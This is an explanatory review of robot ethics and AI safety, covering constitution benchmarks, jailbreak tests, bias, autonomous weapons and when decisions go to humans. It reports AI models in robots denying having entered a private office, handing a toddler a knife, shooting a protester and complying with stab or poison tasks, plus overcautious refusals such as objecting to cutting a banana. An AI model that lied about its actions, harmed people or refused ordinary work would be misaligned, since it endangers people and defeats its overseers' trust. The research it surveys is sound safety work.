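For each risky scene, Gemini also wrote rules to prevent the harm, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The most successful way to combine thousands of these rules was to consider them one at a time, adding each to the constitution only if it was not already covered and created no ethical conflict.

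The team then had a model amend the rules. The model generated a case in which a rule would give a bad result, rewrote the rule to handle it, and repeated the process. For example, Asimov's law on harm, taken literally, would stop a robot surgeon from making the first cut, so the amended law required the robot to minimise harm instead.

This process automates the search for exceptions, which Dancy thought had no obvious end. Over ten rounds, a constitution of 128 rules grew from about 12,500 characters to 298,000, roughly the length of a short novel.

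### What the 84.3 percent measures

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, each in two modes. In normal mode, the model answered the questions. In adversarial mode, they also prompted it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still obey its constitution. This imitates a model that an attacker has corrupted. The last column averages the two modes.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
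|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five amendments | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average agreement with people was 84.3 percent. Five rounds of amendment raised the 32-rule constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 percent, but amending Asimov's laws made them worse. In normal mode, the best constitution scored only about 4 points higher than having no rules, and the 32 rules made the model worse until the team amended them. The top score is probably slightly inflated because it was picked as the highest of 339 scores on the same questions.

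Most of the gain came in adversarial mode. Sermanet and colleagues think that long, specific constitutions hold up better there because they depend less on the model's own idea of goodness. A corrupted model can still tell, for example, whether a robot has left a fenced area. But the comparison with using no constitution is not quite fair. Without rules to check against, the model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, and the adversarial prompt directly reverses that answer.

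A constitution as long as a novel is also slow for a model to process and hard for people to review. A much shorter one, with 32 rules based on science fiction and about 12,500 characters, reached 82.3 percent.

Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend any of these as a universal constitution, because rules have to suit local law, culture and administration. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever a person is nearby, whereas a hospital robot has to work close to people. One generated rule was to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. This would severely limit most robots, but a healthcare provider that requires constant supervision might want it.

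A live demonstration showed why people need to edit the rules. The model objected to cutting a banana because it classified the fruit as fragile, and to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. The objection to the banana was clearly a mistake, but Sermanet and colleagues treat the egg as a moral question that people disagree on. They suggest that rules with very high agreement everywhere could form a shared core, and each place could add its own. Finding that core would require judgements from many countries and settings, which they did not collect.

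### Video and the robot's own body

A second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, followed in September 2025. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe its three parts:

- **Injury:** 319 written scenes based on hospital reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's case in his mouth. The model names the likely injury, rates its severity and judges whether telling the grandmother would help.
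- **Video:** 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds, 94 of which contain a realistic injury. The model has to spot the danger and give the last moment when somebody could have prevented it.
- **Constraints:** 164 pictures, each with a limit on the robot or its task, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms. The model has to point only to objects that respect the limit.

The largest models then available from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the type of injury in the written scenes 92.3 percent of the time on average. They did worse at judging actions, which a robot has to do when it chooses how to respond to danger. The top score was 74 percent for judging an action's effect on the risk and 66 percent for judging how severe an injury would be afterwards.

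The models also recognised risks less well in video than in text. The gap was 40 percent for GPT-5, 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's estimate of the last chance to intervene was within half a second of the human estimate in 56 percent of the clips.

The models did worst when they had to consider the robot's body. They broke the stated limit in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases, often because they misjudged what a particular gripper could hold. More time to reason generally helped. The researchers also trained a robotics model on 200 extra examples that listed each object and checked it against the limit, and it then broke fewer limits than any other model. Smaller models generally scored lower than large ones, which is a problem for robots that need quick answers from an onboard computer.

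Newer models still behave better in text than when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models almost always behaved well in written versions, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these are not rates to expect in a real home. But a designer who tests a constitution only on written questions could badly overestimate how well it will work in a robot.

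### Prejudice and dangerous orders

A model can also bring prejudices from its training data into a robot. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues gave language models tasks that a robot might have around people, such as choosing a facial expression, deciding how close to stand, and helping in a rescue or at home. The models labelled people as untrustworthy if they were described as "gypsy" or "mute", but not if they were described as "European" or "able-bodied".

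Checking instructions against a constitution one at a time could easily miss this, because standing two metres from a visitor breaks no obvious rule. The discrimination shows only when somebody compares how the robot treats different visitors, so designers have to test for it with many cases that differ only in the description of the person.

Azeem and colleagues also gave the models dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions in free-form English. Every model failed by accepting some of them, including instructions to take away a person's mobility aid. The researchers argue that a system that fails such a test is unsafe to deploy until its makers have found and fixed the cause. They suggest that if nobody can show that a general-purpose robot is safe everywhere, it may be better to validate it for one setting.

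Those models are now old, but the problem remains. In September 2026, a group called Robocurve let three AI systems control real two-armed robots and asked them to perform five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the systems explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals were from one model on one task. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that models carried out the dangerous tasks up to 97 percent of the time.

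A robot's behaviour depends heavily on which model controls it. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, had five models control the same simulated delivery robot. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who blocked its way, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anybody. A manufacturer that updates the model in its robots therefore cannot assume that the same constitution will produce the same behaviour.

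### From Gemini Robotics 1.5 to 2.5

Google DeepMind has built its safety research into a series of robot models. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes Gemini Robotics 1.5, compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but together they stop more accidents. The model should stop work when a person enters its area, but the company warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

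Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026. One of its models plans the task and talks to people, and another turns images and language into motor commands. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) calls the planning model the company's safest robotics model so far for obeying physical limits and responding to people nearby. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help.

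The current version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, dates from 10 November 2026. Parada (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for turning vision and language into action, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. On the same day, the company released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether a robot resists unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks.

The company also reported 99.5 percent resistance to such attacks for its Gemini 4 Argon model, compared with 82 percent for the planning model from July. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that the company did not say the 99.5 percent was a score on the new benchmark. The company described Argon as a simulation engine that helped to develop Gemini Robotics 2.5. The figure therefore does not establish how often a robot running Gemini Robotics 2.5 would resist an attack.

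### Interpreted rules and enforced rules

Suppose a care home wants its robot never to serve peanuts to a resident who is allergic to them. It could write this rule in the constitution. The model would then check the meal against the resident's record before deciding whether to serve it. It might recognise unlabelled satay sauce, but it might also overlook the sauce, or accept a visitor's claim that the allergy has gone.

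Alternatively, the kitchen could record the allergens in each meal, and a separate program could keep the tray locked if one of them appeared in the resident's record. This program always gives the same result for the same data, and nobody can talk it into opening the tray. But it can't detect a peanut biscuit that a visitor has put on top.

Like all hand-written rules, both versions need correct information. The version the model interprets can fail even with correct information, because the model may misread the rule, weigh it against something else, or break it in response to a persuasive prompt.

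*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of AI in physical machines, notes that a check on language alone can approve a dangerous movement. The governor that read only task descriptions could make this mistake. The survey recommends keeping the semantic checks and adding run-time checks and hardware safeguards that can block unsafe commands.

A second AI model can also check the first. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate, protected "safety brain" that would examine each command before it reached the motors. They did not build the whole system, but they tested the idea on seven driving situations in which an attack had already made a model issue a dangerous command, such as hitting a pedestrian. The second model caught all seven commands when given the best constitutions, and five when given some of the others. Seven cases are too few for much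 confidence, since a checker that misses a quarter of such commands would still catch all seven about 13 percent of the time (0.75⁷).

The second model is harder to attack because its prompt is fixed and the user does not talk to it. But it still has to interpret rules, and it needs trustworthy sensor data. No constitution will help if somebody tells a robot that the bomb on its back is a cake and the robot cannot check.

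A designer can combine the two kinds of rule by having the model recognise the danger and an ordinary program respond to it. In the live demonstration, the model gave a violation score of 0 percent for cutting a banana and 92 percent for cutting a hand. A program could stop the arm whenever the score passed a threshold. The designer can also let the model add restrictions but not remove them. The model could keep the tray locked because it had detected the biscuit, but it could not unlock a tray that the allergen program had locked.

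### An agreement rate over thousands of actions

The best constitution's agreement rate in normal mode, 87.7 percent, could still produce too many false alarms for a robot. Suppose a care robot considers 5,000 actions a day, 10 of which would be wrong. A checker that is right 87.7 percent of the time about both good and bad actions would catch about nine of the bad ones and miss about one. It would also block about 614 harmless actions a day. Only about one in 70 of its alarms would be real, so the staff would soon ignore them or switch the checker off.

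With 99.5 percent accuracy, the same robot would wrongly block about 25 actions a day and miss a bad one about every 20 days. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would miss about 50 bad actions a day. Errors are also more likely in long tasks. Gemini Robotics 2 can carry out tasks that involve hundreds of decisions. If each decision independently had a 99.5 percent chance of being right, a robot would make 200 of them without an error only about 37 percent of the time.

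These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict how a real robot would perform. The ASIMOV questions deliberately focus on risky scenes, and a model would probably make fewer mistakes on routine tasks such as putting a cup on a shelf. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because robots that share a model and a constitution will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. A fault that is rare in tests could therefore occur every day in a building where that situation is common.

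An agreement rate also counts all errors equally. Refusing to cut a banana lowers the score as much as agreeing to cut a hand, so a designer also needs to know how often the model missed a danger and how severe those dangers were. Jindal and colleagues removed written scenes on which their human raters disagreed too much. That makes the scores more reliable but, as with GenEth, tends to leave out the hardest cases.

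## Which decisions should be reserved for humans

A robot that sometimes misjudges situations could leave its hardest decisions to people. It would still collect the facts and carry out the decision, but a nurse, surgeon or commander would make it. The robot can't leave every decision to them, because a robotic medicine trolley would save a nurse little work if she had to approve each movement. Designers therefore need criteria for which decisions to reserve for people.

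### Five criteria

Five questions recur in the debate:

1. How severe is the harm if the decision is wrong?
2. Can anybody reverse it? A robot can take a tablet out of the drawer again in an hour, but a surgeon can't always repair a cut duct.
3. Do thoughtful people disagree about the right answer? The Andersons, for example, would keep machines out of cases on which ethicists disagree.
4. Does the affected person have a right to have another human being consider her case? European data protection law gives people a limited right of this kind against fully automated decisions with serious effects.
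5. Does somebody need to answer for the result, by explaining it and accepting blame if it was wrong?

Severity and irreversibility are reasons to reserve a decision for humans because robots make mistakes, so these reasons weaken as robots improve. The right to a human judgement and the need for someone to be accountable would still apply even if robots never made mistakes. It is less clear whether moral disagreement depends on robots making mistakes, since nobody can measure a robot's accuracy on a question that has no agreed answer.

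Some severe, irreversible decisions can be left to a machine. An implanted defibrillator decides by itself whether to shock a patient's heart, and a wrong decision can kill her. The device can be left to decide because cardiologists largely agree on when a shock is necessary, the patient accepted the device beforehand, and she could die before anyone answered a request for approval.

### The responsibility gap

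The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) gave the responsibility gap its name in a paper called *The responsibility gap*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control it.
2. A machine that learns while it is in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
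3. When such a machine causes harm because of something it has learned, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war and adds the premise that fighting a war justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and the commander's orders did not determine which targets it chose. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow therefore concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

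The best reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not predict the particular harm. The owner of a dangerous dog can be responsible for a bite without having known whom it would bite. Similarly, a hospital that buys a robot knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour can be held responsible for that choice.

Designers can also remove some of the unpredictability. Arkin told Weng that his team mostly kept machine learning out of its military system because it feared the robot would start to generalise about targets in the field. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, similarly asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. But even if a foundation model learns nothing after it leaves the factory, its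 maker can't predict how it will respond to every scene.

The reply is strongest when the user was reckless. Suppose instead that the aircraft had an excellent record and the commander had good reason to trust it, but it still bombed the surrendering soldiers. When a well-maintained brake fails and someone dies, people accept that no one is to blame. But a pilot who knowingly bombed those soldiers would have committed a war crime. So the argument depends on whether the aircraft's attack is more like a brake failure or more like a crime for which no one is responsible.

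The UN draft says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and tells states to ensure that individuals are accountable. Like the EPSRC principle that responsibility lies with humans, it does not specify which person is to blame. A state could appoint somebody in advance, as with Arkin's responsibility advisor, where an operator types a name to accept responsibility. This would be fair only if the person had enough information and authority to refuse. The responsibility gap is therefore a strong reason to put a named person in charge of a robot, but a weaker reason to have that person make each decision.

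### Dignity and decisions over life

A different argument objects to machines killing people even if they make no mistakes. Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, and Christof Heyns, in a 2013 report as a UN special rapporteur, developed versions of it. In outline:

1. Nobody may take a life without recognising the victim as a person and considering the reasons against killing.
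2. A machine matches sensor readings to a description of a target, and cannot recognise anybody as a person.
3. Letting a machine decide to kill therefore wrongs the victim, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same person.

Critics reply that ordinary warfare often fails this test too. An artillery crew may fire at a map reference without seeing the people there, and some soldiers kill out of hatred. A civilian might also prefer a smaller chance of being killed by a machine to a larger chance of being killed by someone who recognised her humanity. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey opposes autonomous weapons, but in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) she warns against relying on the dignity argument alone.

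Defenders can answer that an officer who orders artillery fire has decided to attack a particular place at a particular time, whereas a person who launches an autonomous weapon may have considered only a type of target. This difference is real but one of degree, because an officer who orders an hour of shelling across a whole valley has not considered each victim either.

A weaker form of the argument also applies in hospitals. A patient may reasonably want a person to decide whether to hold her down, even if a robot would make the same decision and hold her just as gently. She can ask a nurse to reconsider, and the nurse can understand what it is like to be in her position.

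### Whether robots are competent to decide

Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, is concerned with more than killing. A classroom robot might have to decide which behaviour to punish, and a care robot which of an older person's activities to prevent. The argument can be set out in these steps:

1. Such decisions require moral competence and an understanding of the social situation.
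2. Robots lack both. The ones that researchers call ethical work only in narrow settings, and their programmers have largely determined their choices.
3. It is irresponsible to put a robot where it must make decisions it is not competent to make.

Sharkey sees some value in trying to build more capable robots, but considers it more responsible to keep them out of these situations.

Sharkey recounts objections that Matthias raised in 2011 to Arkin's ethical governor. The rules of engagement for Kosovo allowed minimum force against somebody about to commit an act that endangered life, if there was no other way to prevent it. To apply this rule, a robot would have to work out what the person intended to do. Unlike a soldier, the governor also cannot refuse an immoral order, because it only runs its program. Because commanders can override the governor, Matthias thought it should be called an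 ethical advisor.

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examine the case for giving robots moral reasoning. Supporters say that moral reasoning would prevent harm and earn public trust, and that machines might reason about morality better than people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find these reasons inadequate because a robot can work where moral decisions arise without making them, and preventing harm may only require a safe machine. They argue that nobody should develop robots with moral reasoning for sale until supporters make a better case.

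The premise that robots lack understanding now holds only partly. Foundation models answer written questions about social situations well, far better than any system Sharkey could have tested in 2017. But recent models that behaved well in writing still brought a simulated toddler a knife when they controlled a robot, so good written answers are not enough to show that a model will act safely in a robot.

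Another reply is that a robot can do the right thing without being a moral agent. The Andersons distinguish performing the correct action from moral responsibility, which implies free will. If a robot handled patients' refusals of medicine as well as an experienced nurse, in the same variety of cases, the argument from competence would lose most of its force for that task, but the arguments from dignity and responsibility would not.

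Keeping robots away from moral decisions is also harder than it sounds. Any robot that delivers medicine to patients will encounter some who refuse it. A hospital could use the robot only to carry supplies between storerooms, or it could let the robot deliver medicine and refer every refusal to a nurse. In the second case, the robot must still decide how urgently to call the nurse.

### Arkin's case for the machine

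Arkin starts from how soldiers actually behave. A US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, which he cites, found that only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin does not expect robots to be perfect in battle, but is convinced that "they can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". Sharkey lists six reasons he gives:

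- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure.
- It may have better sensors than a person.
- Designers can leave out emotions that would cloud its judgement.
- It would not distort new information to fit what it already expected to see.
- It can combine information from several sources faster.
- It can monitor and report how everybody on the battlefield behaves.

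If Arkin is right, reserving the decision to kill for humans would lead to more civilian deaths. This is a serious objection to the other arguments, but it depends on robots reliably recognising civilians and surrendering soldiers, which he assumed in his simulations. The claim about expectations also looks doubtful for robots that use trained models, which can misclassify a scene because it resembles their training data. Arkin told Weng that such systems should be restricted to high-intensity combat or wars between states, and kept out of modern counter-insurgency, where telling civilians from fighters is especially hard.

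Several of the benefits of armed robots don't require the robot to decide whether to shoot. A person who controls one from a safe distance doesn't need to shoot first in self-defence, and can use the robot's sensors and recordings. Full autonomy adds speed and lets the weapon keep operating when the enemy jams the radio link. These advantages are mainly military and only sometimes humanitarian.

Arkin's argument does expose a weakness in any rule that reserves a decision for humans. Doing nothing is also a choice, as Hooker and Kim objected to the Andersons. Soldiers may die if the weapon protecting them holds fire while it waits for a person, and a patient may break a hip if a care robot stands still while she falls.

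### Lethal force and the UN talks

Killing meets all five criteria. The harm is as severe as possible and irreversible, people disagree about when killing is justified, the victim has a strong claim to human judgement, and someone must be accountable for the death. Most governments accept that people must keep some control over killing, but they disagree about how much and about whether a treaty should require it.

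The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. In the United Nations' transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair reports that the group adopted an agreed text on 4 September.

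The experts' December 2025 draft defines the weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters. According to a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the chair explained that the later wording refers to what a system can do, not what its designers meant it for. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system chooses. On this reading, a weapon that searches a valley and decides which tanks to attack is autonomous even if an officer told it to look for tanks.

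The GGE on LAWS draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed measures such as having a person assess the legal obligations, ensuring that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and limiting the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks. Most of these limits can be set before launch. The draft therefore reserved planning an operation for people, but did not require a person to approve each shot.

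Governments still read the agreed text differently. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless describes the text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a stricter rule, and in an August working paper it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly.

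A UN arms conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without starting negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts instead received a mandate to work out an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide later whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

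As of the end of 2026, the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically requires a human decision before they kill. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed drones that can strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

### Surgery

Surgery is also dangerous and often irreversible, but the case for reserving every movement for a human is much weaker. The patient has agreed to the operation, and surgeons largely agree on what a good result looks like. The decision to operate is also easy to separate from the act of cutting.

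Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a scale of autonomy that makes this separation explicit:

| Level | What the robot does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
| 1 | Guides or steadies the instrument | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Performs a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts and supervises the task |
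| 3 | Proposes ways to do the task, then carries one out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions during the operation | Supervises as a qualified doctor |
| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

The largest moral change comes between levels 3 and 4, when the robot starts to make medical decisions. At level 3, a surgeon still approves the plan and can explain it to the patient.

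In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and partner institutions published experiments in which a robot called SRT-H performed one stage of gallbladder removal: closing the duct and the artery with clips and then cutting them. The researchers trained it on demonstrations of the procedure. One AI model generated short instructions in ordinary language from camera images, either for the next task or to correct a mistake, and another model turned those instructions into movements. The robot completed all 17 tasks in the stage on eight gallbladders without human intervention, but it was slower than an expert surgeon.

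The gallbladders came from pigs and were no longer in a body, so the robot did not have to cope with breathing or bleeding. Eight successes also leave its failure rate very uncertain. A robot that failed 30 percent of the time would still succeed eight times in a row in about 6 percent of such experiments (0.7⁸). Surgeons typically injure the bile duct in fewer than 1 percent of gallbladder operations, so comparing the robot with them would take far more trials.

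SRT-H falls somewhere around levels 2 and 3 on Yang's scale. It chose its next task and corrected its own errors, but within a stage of the operation that people had defined. It did not decide whether the patient needed an operation, or whether to switch to open surgery because the anatomy was unclear. Those decisions depend on how much risk the patient would accept, and surgeons disagree about them more often than about clipping. A hospital could reasonably let a proven robot do the clipping long before it let one make those decisions.

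### Restraining a confused patient

Suppose a patient with delirium, or sudden confusion, gets out of bed at night and heads for the stairs. A robot strong enough to lift her could also hold her back, but holding a frightened person can injure her, and she may remember it as an assault. Staff also disagree about how much risk justifies restraint. In England and Wales, carers may restrain someone who lacks the capacity to decide only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to that person. The restraint must also be proportionate to how likely and serious the harm is.

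A robot would have to judge a patient's capacity, her intentions and the danger within seconds. It might mistake a visitor for a patient, or a determined patient for a confused one. These are good reasons to leave the decision to a nurse, who can also try something that works better than force, such as asking the patient where she wants to go and walking with her.

Designers can easily overlook restraint that doesn't involve holding someone. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 counts restricting a person's freedom of movement as restraint, whether or not she resists. A robot that parks in a doorway or locks a door could therefore restrain her without touching her. Winfield's small robots did something similar when they moved into a "person's" path to keep it out of a hole. A rule that only forbids the robot to hold people would not cover these cases.

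A designer can let a robot act without approval to catch someone who is already falling, provided it lets go once the person is steady. There is no time to ask, the catch lasts a second, and hardly anybody would object.

### Telling a doctor or the family

The patient who refuses her heart drug may add that she doesn't want anybody to know. The Andersons' Nao robot would email her doctor once enough harm had built up. That decision can have lasting effects, though it looks minor compared with surgery because an email injures nobody. The robot can't take the information back, and if the patient's daughter learns of the refusal, the family may treat the patient differently for years.

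The UK's General Medical Council tells doctors that they should usually respect a competent adult's refusal to let them disclose information, even if this leaves the patient, but nobody else, at risk of death or serious harm. Telling a family member against the patient's wishes therefore needs a much stronger reason than telling a doctor who is already treating her. If she can't understand the consequences, or if her silence endangers somebody else, disclosure may be justified.

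The decision seems ideal for a human, but when the robot asks a nurse whether it may reveal the refusal, it has already revealed it to the nurse. The robot could ask without giving her name, though on a small ward the nurse would probably guess who she is.

A better solution is for staff to tell the patient, before the robot starts work, what it reports and to whom, so that she can choose a contact or object. If the hospital requires that the doctor be told about missed heart drugs, she will know this before she confides in the robot. The robot still should not promise to keep a secret that its software will pass on.

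### When the criteria conflict

Severity normally favours asking a person, but in an emergency it can favour acting at once. A simple calculation shows why. Let r be the robot's chance of deciding wrongly, h the person's chance, L the harm from a wrong decision and D the harm caused by the delay. Judged by harm alone, asking is worthwhile if

(r − h) × L > D.

Suppose the robot decides wrongly 10 percent of the time and a nurse 2 percent, and a wrong decision causes 50 units of harm. Asking the nurse then prevents 4 units of harm on average. If each minute of delay causes 1 unit, the robot should ask as long as she answers within four minutes. If each second causes 1 unit, as it might when a patient is close to the stairs, she has four seconds. L increases with the severity of harm from a wrong decision, and D with the severity of harm from waiting.

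The formula leaves out the right to a human judgement and the need for somebody to be accountable for the decision. These can justify a delay that the formula would rule out, especially if the affected person wants a human to decide. But a patient who can't breathe would rarely want to wait for a human. When time is short, a robot may still be able to act despite moral disagreement, because people who disagree about the final decision may agree on a temporary step. Staff who disagree about whether to restrain a confused patient might all accept a robot blocking the stairs for thirty seconds while a nurse runs over.

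A designer who reserves a decision should therefore also specify what the robot does until a person answers, and what it does if nobody does. Reasonable settings for the four cases might look like this:

| Reserved decision | While the robot waits | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a target | Hold fire and keep observing | Hold fire |
| Changing the plan of an operation | Stop cutting and keep the instruments steady | Do not start unless a surgeon is present |
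| Restraining a confused patient | Talk to her, turn on the lights, walk beside her | Block an immediate danger briefly and keep calling |
| Disclosing a refusal against her wish | Explain the risk to her again | Follow what she and the hospital agreed beforehand |

The setting for restraint is the hardest to defend. If the ward is short of staff and nobody answers for twenty minutes, a brief block becomes a long one that nobody has approved. The designer can set a time limit, but when it expires the robot must either let the patient go towards the stairs or keep restraining her without permission. A hospital can avoid that choice only by having enough people on duty to answer.

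## Whether human supervision works in practice

Having enough people on duty helps only if they notice what the robot is doing, understand it and can change it in time. Experiments since the 1940s suggest that people do this badly when a machine rarely goes wrong.

### In, on and out of the loop

A robot with a human in the loop waits for that person to approve its actions, while a robot with a human on the loop acts as the person watches and continues if they do nothing. If a nurse has to leave, for example, the robot waits if she is in the loop but carries on if she is on it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time.

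One robot can combine all three. The care robot might need a nurse's approval before offering a refused tablet again, but it might drive down the corridor while she watches on a screen, and adjust its grip with nobody involved.

Interrupting a robot safely takes more than a stop button. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap, describes robots in which a foundation model chooses the next skill, such as grasping a cup. Because the model may be slow to respond, a separate event monitor tracks the user, the robot's body and the room, and can stop or slow a movement without waiting for the model. If the user calls out that she wants the blue cup instead of the red one, the software must confirm that the arm has stopped and is in a suitable holding position before it starts the new movement. If a nurse stops a robot halfway through lifting a patient, the software must also confirm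 that the robot is in a suitable holding position, because letting go would be worse than continuing the lift.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person with a button may still lack control. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
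- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

Suppose the care robot keeps offering a tablet because its schedule requires it, although the doctor cancelled the drug an hour ago. The robot fails the tracking condition, because the doctor's reason for cancelling doesn't affect what it does. If the only person in charge is a temporary nurse who has never learned how the robot works, the robot also fails the tracing condition.

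Neither condition requires anyone to watch the robot continuously. The implanted defibrillator probably meets both, because it responds to the facts that cardiologists care about and a doctor who understands it chose to implant it. A clerk who approves every action without understanding them does not provide meaningful control. The tracing condition also narrows the responsibility gap, since somebody has to understand the system before it starts work. But the account does not specify how well a system must respond to reasons, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether a system passes.

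### How a robot can tell that it should ask

A robot can refer a hard decision to a person only if it recognises that the decision is hard. Language models often give wrong answers confidently. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, offer a method called KnowNo, which uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask:

1. A language model proposes up to four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
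2. The model gives each option a score, and the scores add up to 1.
3. The software keeps every option that scores at or above a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from calibration. The designers collect N example situations and mark the correct option in each. They also choose ε, the failure rate they will tolerate. For each example, the software calculates

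κ = 1 − (score of the correct option).

It sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This value is called q̂, and the threshold is 1 − q̂.

With 400 examples and a tolerated failure rate of 15 percent, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st value is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2. The correct option therefore scored at least 0.2 in at least 341 of the 400 examples.

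Now suppose a patient answers "not now" when the care robot brings her tablet. To keep the example short, the model proposes only three steps:

| Option | Score | At or above 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Come back in an hour | 0.62 | Yes |
| Record a refusal and put the tablet away | 0.27 | Yes |
| Leave the tablet by the bed | 0.11 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks her whether she would like the tablet later or not at all. A robot that always chose the highest score would have come back in an hour, even if she had meant to refuse. If the scores had been 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only one option would have remained and the robot would have acted without asking.

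### What the method guarantees

Conformal prediction guarantees that

P(the correct option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε.

In this example, the robot chooses correctly at least 85 percent of the time if the person always picks the correct option when she sees it. The basic guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. To be 99 percent sure that it holds for the set they actually drew, Ren and colleagues calibrate more strictly, aiming for a failure rate of about 11 percent instead of 15 with 400 examples.

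The model's scores don't have to be accurate probabilities; a worse model asks for help more often. With the language model PaLM-2L, a robot in an office kitchen asked for help in 67 percent of tasks. In a version without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 asked in 86 percent, partly because it favoured options labelled D and E regardless of their content.

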